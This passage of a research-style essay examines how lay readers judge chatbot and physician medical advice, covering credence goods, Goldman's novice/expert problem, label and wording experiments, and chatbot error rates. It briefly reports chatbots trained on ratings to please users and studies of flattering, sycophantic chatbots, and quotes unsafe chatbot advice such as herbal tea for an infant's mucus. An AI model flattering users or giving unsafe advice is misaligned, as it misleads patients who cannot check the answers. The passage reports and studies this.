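| Physician | Lung reduction is an elective procedure, not a treatment for an acute problem | A reference work could confirm it, and it agrees with the rest of the reply |

GPT-3's sentence is on topic, clear, polite and consistent, so it passes every check a lay reader can make without help. It may also match what the reader already knows, or thinks they know. Surgeons do use lung volume reduction to treat severe emphysema, a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs. Subcutaneous emphysema is a different condition with a similar name. The person asking may have confused the two, and GPT-3's answer would not correct the mistake.

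The physician's reply is also flawed because it never states outright that these are two different conditions, so a reader could finish it and still wonder why lung surgery doesn't help. Neither reply mentions that lung surgery can itself cause air to leak under the skin. A patient considering the operation would want to know that, and nothing in either reply would lead a lay reader to ask about it.

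The physician's details make the reply easier to check, but they are not evidence that it is right until someone checks them. Suppose a chatbot had answered that the surgery works because smaller lungs leave room in the chest for the trapped air to drain back. This is nonsense, but its cause and remedy seem to fit together, so it would probably persuade more people than GPT-3's vague sentence did. Newer chatbots routinely explain their answers, and a reader who trusts an answer simply because it has an explanation would trust this one too.

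### Why following the advice teaches so little

Patients often can't learn which medical advice is good by following it, and a classification from economics helps explain why. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished between goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them before buying and goods they can judge only by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of the first kind, called search goods, and wine as an example of the second, called experience goods. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, which buyers can't fully judge even afterwards. Car repair is a typical example, because the car may run well whether or not it needed the new part.

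A single product can have search, experience and credence qualities. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends applying the terms search and experience to a good's attributes instead of the whole good, and Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, also writes of search and experience "qualities". This approach suits medical answers. In a reply about a rash, the tone is a search quality, since the reader can judge it at once. Whether the recommended cream stops the itching is an experience quality, and whether the rash needed a cream at all is a credence quality.

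Outcomes can mislead in both directions. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a patient feels equally well after an appendix operation whether or not it was necessary. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was healthy at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something. More generally, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers can see whether they still have the problem, but if it has gone, they can't tell whether they received the right treatment or more than they needed.

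An invented example shows how little a recovery teaches. Suppose 90% of people with a certain complaint recover within a month after bad advice, because it usually passes by itself, and 95% recover after good advice. A patient who starts out thinking that a chatbot's advice is as likely to be good as bad, and then recovers, should raise the probability that it was good by this calculation:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51.4%

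The recovery raises the probability by 1.4 percentage points. If each complaint were a separate test of whether the chatbot generally gives good advice, the patient would need about 41 recoveries in a row to become 90% confident that it does. A failure to recover would change the probability more, lowering it from 50% to 33%, but at most one patient in ten would have that experience.

Patients also never see what would have happened if they had ignored the advice. The woman with the swollen calf may rest her leg, as the chatbot suggested, and feel better in a week. She still could not tell whether she had a strain or a clot that happened to do no harm. Researchers address this problem by giving different advice to large groups and comparing the results, which a single patient cannot do.

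A related difficulty arises before the patient does anything. Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) argues that buyers often can't tell what information is worth, because if they knew enough to measure its value, they would already have it. Experience usually makes up for such ignorance, but less so in medicine. Nintil's *Kenneth Arrow on the welfare economics of medical care, a critical assessment* contrasts cancer treatment or a hip operation with buying a mango, where most people know what a good one is like or have a friend who does.

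Some evidence suggests that knowing more medicine protects patients. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to have one of seven major operations. Physicians may recognise operations they don't need, or surgeons may be slower to propose them to a colleague. But physicians' families may be healthier or less keen on surgery, so we can't attribute the whole gap to knowledge.

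Most writing on credence goods is about sellers who cheat, for example by replacing parts that work. A chatbot collects no fee for an operation it recommends, which removes one reason to expect bad advice but doesn't make unintentional errors any easier to spot.

### Choosing whom to believe

People who can't judge a piece of advice may still be able to judge the adviser. Socrates asks in Plato's *Charmides* whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The best-known modern account is Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which describes a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no reliable opinion on their subject. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help the novice decide which to trust. People who rate medical answers blind lack most of this evidence, and people who use a chatbot get some of it in a weak form.

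| Kind of evidence | In a blind rating of one reply | When someone knowingly asks a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Only the reasons in the reply, with no opponent to challenge them | As many reasons as the user asks for |
| Agreement from other experts | None | Other chatbots and websites, which may share sources |
| Credentials and appraisals by other experts | None | Exam results and published tests, perhaps of an older version |
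| Interests and biases | Unknown | No fee for treatment, but a company that wants people to keep using it |
| Track record | Unknown | The user's own past questions, often without a known right answer |

When readers don't know who wrote an answer, its arguments are the main evidence they have left, but novices have trouble using them. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't judge. Novices can still compare how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't follow the details. Shekar and colleagues' readers couldn't make this comparison because they saw one answer at a time.

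Goldman thought a quick, smooth response was a far weaker sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give one without knowing more. He cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a person's manner is least trustworthy where people pay for a convincing one. That warning seems even more apt for chatbots, because they can produce smooth answers with no extra effort and, as Cristianini pointed out, companies can use people's ratings to train them to please. Readers in comparison studies may be relying on smoothness, which was never a very good sign of expertise and has since become a worse one.

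Agreement helps only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule, which gives the change in the odds that a claim is true once a novice learns that source A believes it and then that source B does too:

new odds = old odds × P(A believes it | true) / P(A believes it | false) × P(B believes it | A does, true) / P(B believes it | A does, false)

Suppose source A supports 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Its support doubles the odds that a claim is true, so a probability of 50% rises to 67%. If source B is just as reliable and reaches its view independently, its support doubles the odds again, and the probability rises to 80%. But if B merely repeats A, the probability stays at 67%. Even if B sometimes disagrees with A, its agreement adds nothing when it is equally likely to go along with A whether the claim is true or false.

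Among the Saudi patients whom Alzghaibi surveyed, 55% agreed that they use a chatbot to verify health information from social media or other websites, and 46% agreed that it helps them tell reliable information from misinformation. If the chatbot learned from texts that repeat a source's mistake, its agreement is little evidence that the claim is true. Asking a second chatbot may not help much, because its developers probably trained it on many of the same texts. Disagreement can still be useful, since it shows that at least one of the sources is wrong.

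Philosophers dispute how far Goldman's argument about agreement holds. In a comment that Goldman prints, John Pollock suggested that novices should treat experts as independent unless they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that this would be a poor starting assumption because people in the same field very often influence each other. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's case is not true in general and that his proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

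If people are good at choosing whom to follow, a large following suggests that the leader is reliable, so even dependent opinions could help a novice who doesn't already know this. The size of the following probably helps less with chatbots. Many people use them for health advice, but most of these users can't check the answers either, so their number mainly shows that the answers are convenient or persuasive.

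Lay readers can rely more on a physician's credentials than on a chatbot's. Shekar and colleagues mention that GPT-4 beat the passing score on practice material for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. That is evidence of knowledge, but a medical student who passes the same exam must also treat patients under supervision before working alone. Exam questions also usually include the facts needed to answer them, while patients on a forum often leave such facts out.

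To show how interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Physicians can also have a financial interest in their own advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite research in which the number of caesarean deliveries responded to how much more insurers paid for them than for ordinary births. People who rate answers without knowing the source can't take such interests into account.

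Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. People who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. In the same way, he argued, a novice can watch an expert treat a sick person and see that the patient recovers "faster than untreated systems do". Individual patients usually can't make that comparison with untreated cases, for the reasons given above. Track records are most useful for definite predictions that can turn out to be wrong. A patient can check a chatbot's claim that a fever should pass within three days, but no outcome could have counted against GPT-3's sentence about lung surgery.

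Some philosophers think people need much less evidence than this to believe what they hear. Tyler Burge, whom Goldman discusses, holds that we may accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless we have stronger reasons not to. On that view, readers who called a clear but inaccurate answer valid may have been reasonable. Goldman replies that what we learn about a speaker can change whether it is reasonable to believe them. In his example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the colours of passing cars. It is reasonable to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. People who rate answers without knowing who or what wrote them can't use this kind of information about the source.

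*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* separates two ways of deciding whom to believe. A person can assess the issue directly or assess the reliability of the people who speak about it. The paper calls the first approach extremely unpromising for lay people, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. Blind ratings are so hard for lay readers because they leave them with little else. Researchers have a good reason to hide who wrote each text, since they want readers to compare the texts without prejudice. But the results can't show how well the same people would do in ordinary life, where they can find out who is giving the advice.

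### Satisfied patients and good care

Patients have much the same problem judging their doctors, and researchers have studied it for longer. *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care* (Chang, Hays and colleagues, 2006) compared the ratings of 236 frail older Americans with a detailed check of whether they had received the recommended care for their conditions. Patients gave higher ratings when their doctors communicated better, but the ratings had no significant association with the technical quality of care. With 236 patients, the study could have missed a modest link, but the result is what one would expect if patients can easily judge communication but not whether their treatment is correct.

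Online reviews fit the same pattern. *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality, value, and peer review* (Daskivich et al., 2018) found no significant association between consumer ratings and performance scores for 78 specialists at one medical centre. This sample is also small, and people who post reviews may not be typical patients.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012) found that, among nearly 52,000 American adults, those most satisfied with their doctors spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied. In the subgroup with mortality data, the most satisfied were also 26% more likely to die during follow-up. One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need. But very ill people may also see their doctors more often, come to like them, and die sooner for reasons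 unrelated to their care. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for the illnesses and health ratings in their data, but a survey can't capture everything that makes one patient sicker than another. The study is therefore weak evidence that satisfaction causes harm, though it is somewhat better evidence that satisfied patients haven't necessarily had better care.

Other studies have found that patients' ratings track quality. *Patients' Perception of Hospital Care in the United States* (Jha and colleagues, 2008) found that hospitals with more satisfied patients gave somewhat better clinical care. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience was generally associated with safer and more effective care. Confounding could affect these results too. A hospital with enough nurses may answer call buttons quickly and also give drugs on time, so patients' ratings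 would follow clinical quality even if no patient could judge it directly.

The findings may disagree partly because the researchers compared different things. A hospital's average rating covers hundreds of patients, which removes much of the noise in individual opinions, while Chang and colleagues looked at each patient's rating of their own care. Patients' reports of particular events, such as whether anyone explained a new drug, are probably also more informative than an overall score.

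None of this research is about chatbots. A hospital patient can see whether staff wash their hands and whether the pain gets better, and good hospitals may well do better on both. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has only the text. If a chatbot's writing style improves much faster than its accuracy, or its accuracy varies while its style stays the same, even the modest link found in hospitals could disappear for chatbots.

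### What patients know better than doctors

Patients are the better judges of some points, such as what they have already tried, which drugs they really take, and whether a symptom is new. A doctor may recommend a standard drug that once made the patient ill, and the patient can recognize that the advice is wrong for them. Patients can also notice when a reply ignores something they wrote, as in the exchange where the chatbot recommended a heart evaluation that was already under way.

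A lay reader can also check whether an answer considers the patient's values. Suppose an operation offers a good chance of less pain and a small chance of a permanently weak hand. A surgeon can estimate both chances far better than the patient can, but only the patient can decide how much a weak hand matters, and a violinist may decide differently from a retired teacher. If a reply recommends the operation without asking about this, the patient can notice the omission without any medical knowledge.

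Most lay readers in the comparison studies were reading about strangers, so they could use little of this knowledge, which is some of the best evidence a lay reader has. Shekar and colleagues list this as a limitation. Participants could judge whether the reply to the football player was clear, but they could not tell whether he had injured a finger before or could still grip with his fingers taped together.

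Real patients might be better at noticing advice that doesn't fit them. But they might also be too ready to believe good news, such as that a lump is harmless, because they badly want to hear it. And knowing their own history helps only if they can tell which parts of it matter. The woman with the swollen calf knows that she has just taken a long flight, but unless she also knows that long flights raise the risk of clots, she can't tell that a reply about pulled muscles should have mentioned clots.

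## How wording and the named source change trust

Readers who can't check whether a medical answer is correct still react to its wording and named source. In several experiments, trust changed when researchers altered the wording or the source without making the answer more accurate.

### Length and detail

The cleanest test of explanation length used exam and trivia questions, not medical advice. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) attached explanations of different lengths to answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2. Each of 179 participants read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was correct. For a given answer, some people saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some a short one (24 to 34 words), and some only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is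 [A]".

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a participant would rate the correct one as more likely to be right about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, compared with 50% for guessing.

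Long explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two raised confidence. It does show that people gave credit for something unrelated to whether the answer was right. They also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Lay readers of medical answers often know little about the subject too, so the result probably applies to them, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with medical questions.

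Studies that only correlate length with ratings are much harder to use. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* found that survey participants were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but that the length of the AI replies made no difference. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cancer patients did the reverse, rating longer replies from Claude higher for empathy, while the length of the physicians' replies hardly mattered.

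The two studies may conflict because one asked about satisfaction and the other about empathy. But neither assigned reply length at random, so, as in the Reddit study, the longer replies may have differed in other ways. If a chatbot's replies are all about equally long, their length also varies too little to reveal a correlation, even if a much shorter reply would have annoyed everyone.

### Tone and warmth

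In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were most confident in answers containing "I am sure", less confident in those containing "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those containing "I am not sure", whichever model supplied the answer.

Tone seemed to matter much less in the medical survey by Denecke and Gabarron, where the chatbot answers came in a confident or a tentative style. Averaging their published scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, gives this:

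| Answers | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident style (5) | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate, tentative style (5) | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate, confident style (3) | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Inaccurate, tentative style (2) | 4.10 | 3.73 |

The style instruction seems not to have worked, since readers rated the tentative answers as sounding just as confident as the confident ones (first column). They also rated inaccurate answers as sounding less confident than accurate ones, even though the inaccurate claim that heartburn is never dangerous is very assertive. Apparently people who disagree with an answer also rate it as sounding less confident, so this rating doesn't measure tone alone.

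The survey therefore can't show that tone has no effect on trust. The confident and tentative answers also gave different advice, so any gap between them could come from the content. Some participants wrote that words such as "probably" and "maybe" lowered their trust, at least according to the language models that Denecke and Gabarron used to sort the comments. (No human checked the sorting.)

The effect of warmth is even harder to determine, partly because people disagree about whether they want it from a machine. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a survey of caregivers about chatbot guidance on children's infections, found that warmth affected satisfaction overall. But 18 of the caregivers rejected empathetic language from AI entirely as performative or manipulative. An average can obscure people like these, who find medical advice less believable when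 it is kindly worded.

A friendly manner may also affect trust differently depending on what the chatbot does next. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment on flattery, found that changing position to suit the user lowered trust in chatbots that complimented the user but raised it in neutral ones. People may see a change of mind as open-mindedness in a neutral adviser but as more flattery in a complimentary one.

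### Advice that sounds right

Advice can also lose trust because it surprises people, even when it is correct. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults advice about cholesterol and chest discomfort. Half saw advice most people would expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat or going to the emergency room. The other half saw advice the researchers considered accurate but counterintuitive, such as eating full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates, or treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

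The expected advice scored 3.46 out of 5 for credibility, and the surprising advice scored 3.12. Trust differed even though the two versions were supposedly equally accurate. The difference isn't purely an effect of wording, because the versions recommend different things.

The gap was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20). Landrum and colleagues suggest that people rely more on gut feeling when the stakes are high. Readers may instead have been sensible. Someone with chest discomfort who follows wrong advice to stay at home may die, whereas an unnecessary trip to the emergency room takes an evening and some money. A reader who can't verify that a heart attack is unlikely has good reason to hold the reassuring answer to a higher standard.

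### The same advice under different names

The best evidence on source labels comes from experiments in which everyone reads identical text. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such experiments. The first had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had a sample of 1,230 that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read four exchanges, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers told each participant that the replies came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI.

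In the first experiment, people who saw the physician label rated the advice as more reliable (Cohen's d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than people who saw the AI label. These effects are small. At a d of 0.28, a randomly chosen rating from the physician group is higher than one from the AI group about 58% of the time. The label made no detectable difference to how easy people found the advice to understand.

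Replies labeled "human + AI" were rated almost the same as those labeled AI alone. They scored 0.29 lower for reliability and 0.26 lower for empathy than replies labeled as a physician's. "Human + AI" was the only accurate label of the three, because ChatGPT had drafted all the replies and a physician had then edited and checked them.

The second experiment found the same pattern and also asked about following the advice, which people were less willing to do if they thought AI had been involved (d of at least 0.31). They were about equally likely to save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies: 19.3% in the physician group, 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the combined group. With 410 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real gap of five percentage points between the physician and AI groups. Saving a link may also show curiosity more than trust, and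 nobody could go on to use the service because it did not exist.

Exclusions are less likely to have biased the results of Reis and colleagues than those of Ruben and colleagues, who removed 41% of their recruits. Reis and colleagues removed nobody from their first experiment for forgetting the label, and 9.4% from their second. But neither experiment had a group without a label, so they can't show whether the "AI" label lowered the ratings or the "physician" label raised them.

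*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. The researchers sent surveys to a volunteer panel made up almost entirely of past and current patients, and 1,455 of the 2,511 members responded. The surveys described three messages from a patient: a request for a medication refill, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Each message had one reply written by physicians and one written by GPT-3.5 that physicians had checked and barely changed. The researchers showed every reply with a statement that a human had written it, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement about who wrote it.

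Readers' satisfaction was 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for the AI's replies than for the physicians' (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37). They also felt more cared for by the AI's replies, by 0.43 points. Telling readers that AI wrote the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with telling them a human wrote it (0.05 to 0.22), and by 0.09 points compared with telling them nothing (0.01 to 0.17). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between readers told a human wrote the reply and those told nothing. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. If so, the AI label would be the one that affects ratings in this setting.

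Most people were satisfied with the replies, including 78.0% of those told that AI wrote them, 82.0% of those told that a human did and 81.0% of those told nothing. A clinic that disclosed its use of AI would therefore lose very few satisfied readers. The label result is more reliable than the text result because the label comparison kept the wording the same, while the text comparison used only three pairs of replies, and other physicians might have written better ones.

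### Guessing who wrote an answer

Some readers can work out the source of an unlabeled answer. Nov and colleagues showed 392 American adults ten patients' questions, each followed by a reply from a health care provider or from ChatGPT. People correctly identified about 65% of each kind of reply. Readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues correctly identified between 50% and 53%.

Several differences could explain the gap. Nov and colleagues offered participants up to three dollars extra for correct guesses and told them that five of the ten replies came from a chatbot. All the human replies came from one provider, so participants could learn that person's habits, whereas the HealthTap replies in the other study presumably came from many doctors. ChatGPT's style was also easier to recognise than GPT-3's.

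In one printed pair of replies, on lowering blood sugar, the provider's reply rambles a little, omits commas and mentions group classes at the YMCA. ChatGPT's reply is grammatical and orderly, and ends by recommending a dietitian. The two are close in length, so readers had to judge by style and content.

Readers correctly guessed the source of a reply 49% to 86% of the time, depending on the question. Some replies contained clear signs of their source and others contained none. The average was 65%, though with only ten questions it could easily have been several points higher or lower. A reader with that accuracy still misidentifies about one in three replies, so blinding at this level is imperfect but still quite useful.

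Ratings also correlate with people's guesses about who wrote the advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice at about chance level, but gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. This may not be another label effect, since nobody assigned these beliefs at random and the clinicians may have guessed "expert" whenever they liked the advice.

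### Preferring doctors, and preferring the chatbot's text

People who say in surveys that they prefer doctors can still rate chatbots' answers higher, because they are judging a source in the survey and a text when they rate answers. An experiment that varies both the text and its named source can measure the two preferences separately.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports another such experiment, in addition to those by Ruben and colleagues and the Duke team. It had 142 participants, mostly young adults. The researchers took health professionals' answers from a published collection, had GPT-4 answer the same questions at about the same length, and labeled both sets of answers with either the true source or the false one. The last column of the table is the advantage of the chatbot's text minus the drop caused by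 the AI label, which shows how the chatbot compares when every answer is labeled truthfully.

| Experiment and measure (five-point scales) | Human text | Advantage of chatbot text | Cost of AI label | Chatbot's lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues, trust | Forum posts | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Cavalier and colleagues, satisfaction | Physicians' messages | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
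| Sun and colleagues, trust | Professional answers of similar length | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.14 |

Raters favored chatbot answers strongly over forum posts and slightly over messages that physicians wrote for the study, but they favored professional answers of the same length over the chatbot's. The penalty for labeling an answer as a chatbot's also varies, but less than the advantage of its text. So whether people prefer the chatbot once they know the source depends largely on how good the human answer is. Three experiments with different raters and measures can't prove this, but chatbots also had smaller leads over better human answers in other studies.

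The 0.08 advantage in Sun and colleagues' experiment may not be real. They report it as significant (p = 0.024), but each participant saw only one kind of text, and a gap that small between two groups of about 70 people would normally be well within chance. The test may have treated each person's six ratings as coming from six different people.

Stated trust also differs from ratings of actual answers in that it is lower when the chatbot's job is more clinical. After the guessing task, Nov and colleagues asked participants how much they could trust a chatbot with various jobs. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5 for logistical matters such as appointments, 3.52 for preventive care, 2.90 for diagnosis and 2.89 for treatment.

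Despite this, three experiments found no sign that an AI label lowers ratings more on a serious question than on a trivial one. In the Duke study, the effect of disclosure did not differ significantly between a refill request and a possible cancer. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between questions about general information, symptoms and treatment, and Landrum and colleagues found none between diet and chest discomfort. People asked about a chatbot that gives treatment advice have to imagine the advice, and many imagine it going wrong, whereas people shown a sensible answer mostly judge the answer itself.

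*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* measures trust in the source alone, since its 1,276 participants rated a physician without seeing any advice. They rated the physician's trustworthiness 3.88 out of 5 when AI was not mentioned, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when the physician used AI, even for administrative work.

Reis and colleagues call the label effect an anti-AI bias, which seems too strong if it means that readers are making a mistake. Readers can't check the answer's content, and they don't know that the same text was also shown under a different label. If they believe that doctors are right more often, a doctor's name is evidence for the answer. Participants in Sun and colleagues' survey gave reasons of this kind, including that professionals have moral and professional obligations not to misinform people. Whether the extra trust is justified depends on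 whether doctors' answers are more accurate, which an experiment with identical texts can't test.

### Has the cost of an AI label shrunk?

Chatbots have become far more familiar since 2023, so people might mind the chatbot label less now. A study's publication date is a poor guide to when its participants were surveyed. The Duke experiment was published in March 2025, but its participants answered in the last months of 2023.

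Landrum and colleagues collected the most recent data among these medical experiments in July 2025. They attributed the same advice to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The human nurse's advice scored 3.53 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. The published intervals suggest that ChatGPT trailed the human nurse by a d of roughly 0.3, and the AI nurse by a little under 0.4. Reis and colleagues had found a d of 0.28 for reliability. The two studies differ in country, profession and questions, but there is no sign that the gap between human and AI sources had narrowed by then.

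The newer gap, reported by Landrum and colleagues, may be somewhat inflated because they removed anyone who could not correctly name the source. They also deleted those participants' data, so nobody can check how many people failed or which label they had seen. As in the study by Ruben and colleagues, the result describes readers who notice and remember a label.

People with more experience of generative AI rated all three sources as more competent. The human nurse's lead over the AI nurse was a little smaller among them, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Scepticism of doctors was more clearly linked to ratings of the AI nurse. More sceptical people found it more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not extend to ChatGPT.

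In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 participants, a basic AI disclosure made no detectable difference compared with no label. But the participants were judging an AI system, and probably many of them already knew that, so the disclosure shouldn't have changed much. The study also doesn't appear to have been about medical advice, so it provides little evidence about how disclosure would affect a patient who assumes that a doctor wrote the message.

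### Labels on wrong answers

An AI label would be most useful if it reduced readers' trust in wrong answers but not in right ones. The little evidence available does not suggest that labels do this. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, the label reduced trust in accurate chatbot answers more than in low-accuracy ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

Most of the other label experiments used only accurate advice, so they can't show how a label affects trust in inaccurate advice. Landrum and colleagues came closest by including counterintuitive advice, which readers found less believable. Its credibility fell by about the same amount whether it was attributed to a human nurse or an AI, so the AI label didn't make people more suspicious of advice that sounded wrong.

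Outside medicine, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics. Some readers saw it under a human author's name and others under ChatGPT's. Both groups were more inclined to agree with the article's claims than people who had read something unrelated, and the two bylines did not differ significantly. This first experiment had about 100 people per group, which gave it only an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Reis and colleagues. A second experiment also found that the article swayed readers under either name.

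Another group first read a passage explaining why AI systems make things up. Their general trust in AI fell, but the article influenced them about as much as before.

A label that lowers trust in every answer equally can still prevent some harm, but it also leads readers to reject correct answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the label leads one reader in twenty to reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 answers, readers would then reject 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones. Those who reject a right answer lose little more than time if they phone a doctor instead, but if they do nothing, some of them will have ignored a correct warning.

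## What people do with the answers, and how often the answers are wrong

How much a reader should trust a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong. A reader who never catches mistakes can still do well by trusting a source that almost never makes them. A wrong answer does harm only if the reader misses the mistake, acts on it, and would have had a better result with the right answer.

A rough calculation shows how much these steps matter. In a July 2026 test described below, ChatGPT-5.5 made a major safety error in 3.3% of its replies, or 33 in 1,000. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, an average of 23% of participants accepted the inaccurate answers. In the blind experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. At those rates, readers would accept between 8 and 29 of the 33 errors. If half of the readers who believed an error acted on it, that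 would be 4 to 14 people, some of whom would recover anyway.

The calculation mixes different models, questions and readers. The figure of one half is invented, because Shekar and colleagues only asked readers whether they would follow the advice.

### Errors in replies to patients' questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested four public chatbots in late 2024 with 222 primary care questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Fifteen physicians judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called a reply unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. They rated as unsafe 5.0% of the replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13.1% from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 13.5% from GPT-4o. When they also counted omissions and other faults, they found problems in 21.6%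 of Claude's replies, 27.5% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's.

Some of the faults were dangerous. When asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water and herbal tea without warning that these can kill an infant. Other objections assumed a worse situation than the one described. The physician who read GPT-4o's advice about a swallowed penny pointed out that the child might have swallowed a button battery instead. Only one physician rated each reply, so the rates depend heavily on how strict that physician was. The researchers chose questions that ask for advice because these have the most potential for harm, so the error rate across everything people ask is probably lower.

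No physician answered the 222 questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues expect physicians to give unsafe replies far less than 5% of the time, because physicians usually know the patient and can see the record. But they write that nobody knows the rate. In Bai and colleagues' study of cancer patients' messages, the rate of potentially harmful errors in replies about treatment was 1.5% for physicians and 2.9% for GPT-4.

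The four chatbots often failed on different questions. All four gave a problematic reply to only nine, including how to treat hypothermia and what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. If their failures had been unrelated, this would have happened about twice, and if they had overlapped as much as possible, 48 times. Asking a second chatbot would therefore expose some errors. (The same physician rated all four replies to a question, so strict raters may have increased the overlap.)

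The most recent error rates come from Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems through their ordinary web interfaces. Two respiratory physicians scored the replies blind, using standards a panel of clinicians had set beforehand.

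| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Advised less urgent care than needed | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| The same, for the 50 emergencies | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

A third of the questions described emergencies, presumably a far larger share than chatbots usually receive. ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency for four of the 50 emergencies (8%) and three of the other 100 questions (3%), or 4.7% overall. If only one question in twenty were an emergency, the overall rate would be a little over 3%, but the rate would still be 8% for emergencies, when people most need a right answer.

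These rates are also imprecise. ChatGPT-5.5's 3.3% is five replies out of 150, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 7.6%. The difference between GPT-4o's 13.5% and ChatGPT-5.5's 3.3% doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different questions and defined errors differently. The newer model is very likely safer, but how much safer is unknown.

### Chatbots and physicians on HealthBench

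HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, includes physician replies to compare with the chatbots', which Xiao and colleagues did not have. It consists of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote lists of points that good replies should include or avoid. Each reply's score depends on how well it follows the list.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working without AI scored lowest in tests with OpenAI's September 2024 models, but could improve those models' replies by editing them. By April 2025, unedited replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians.

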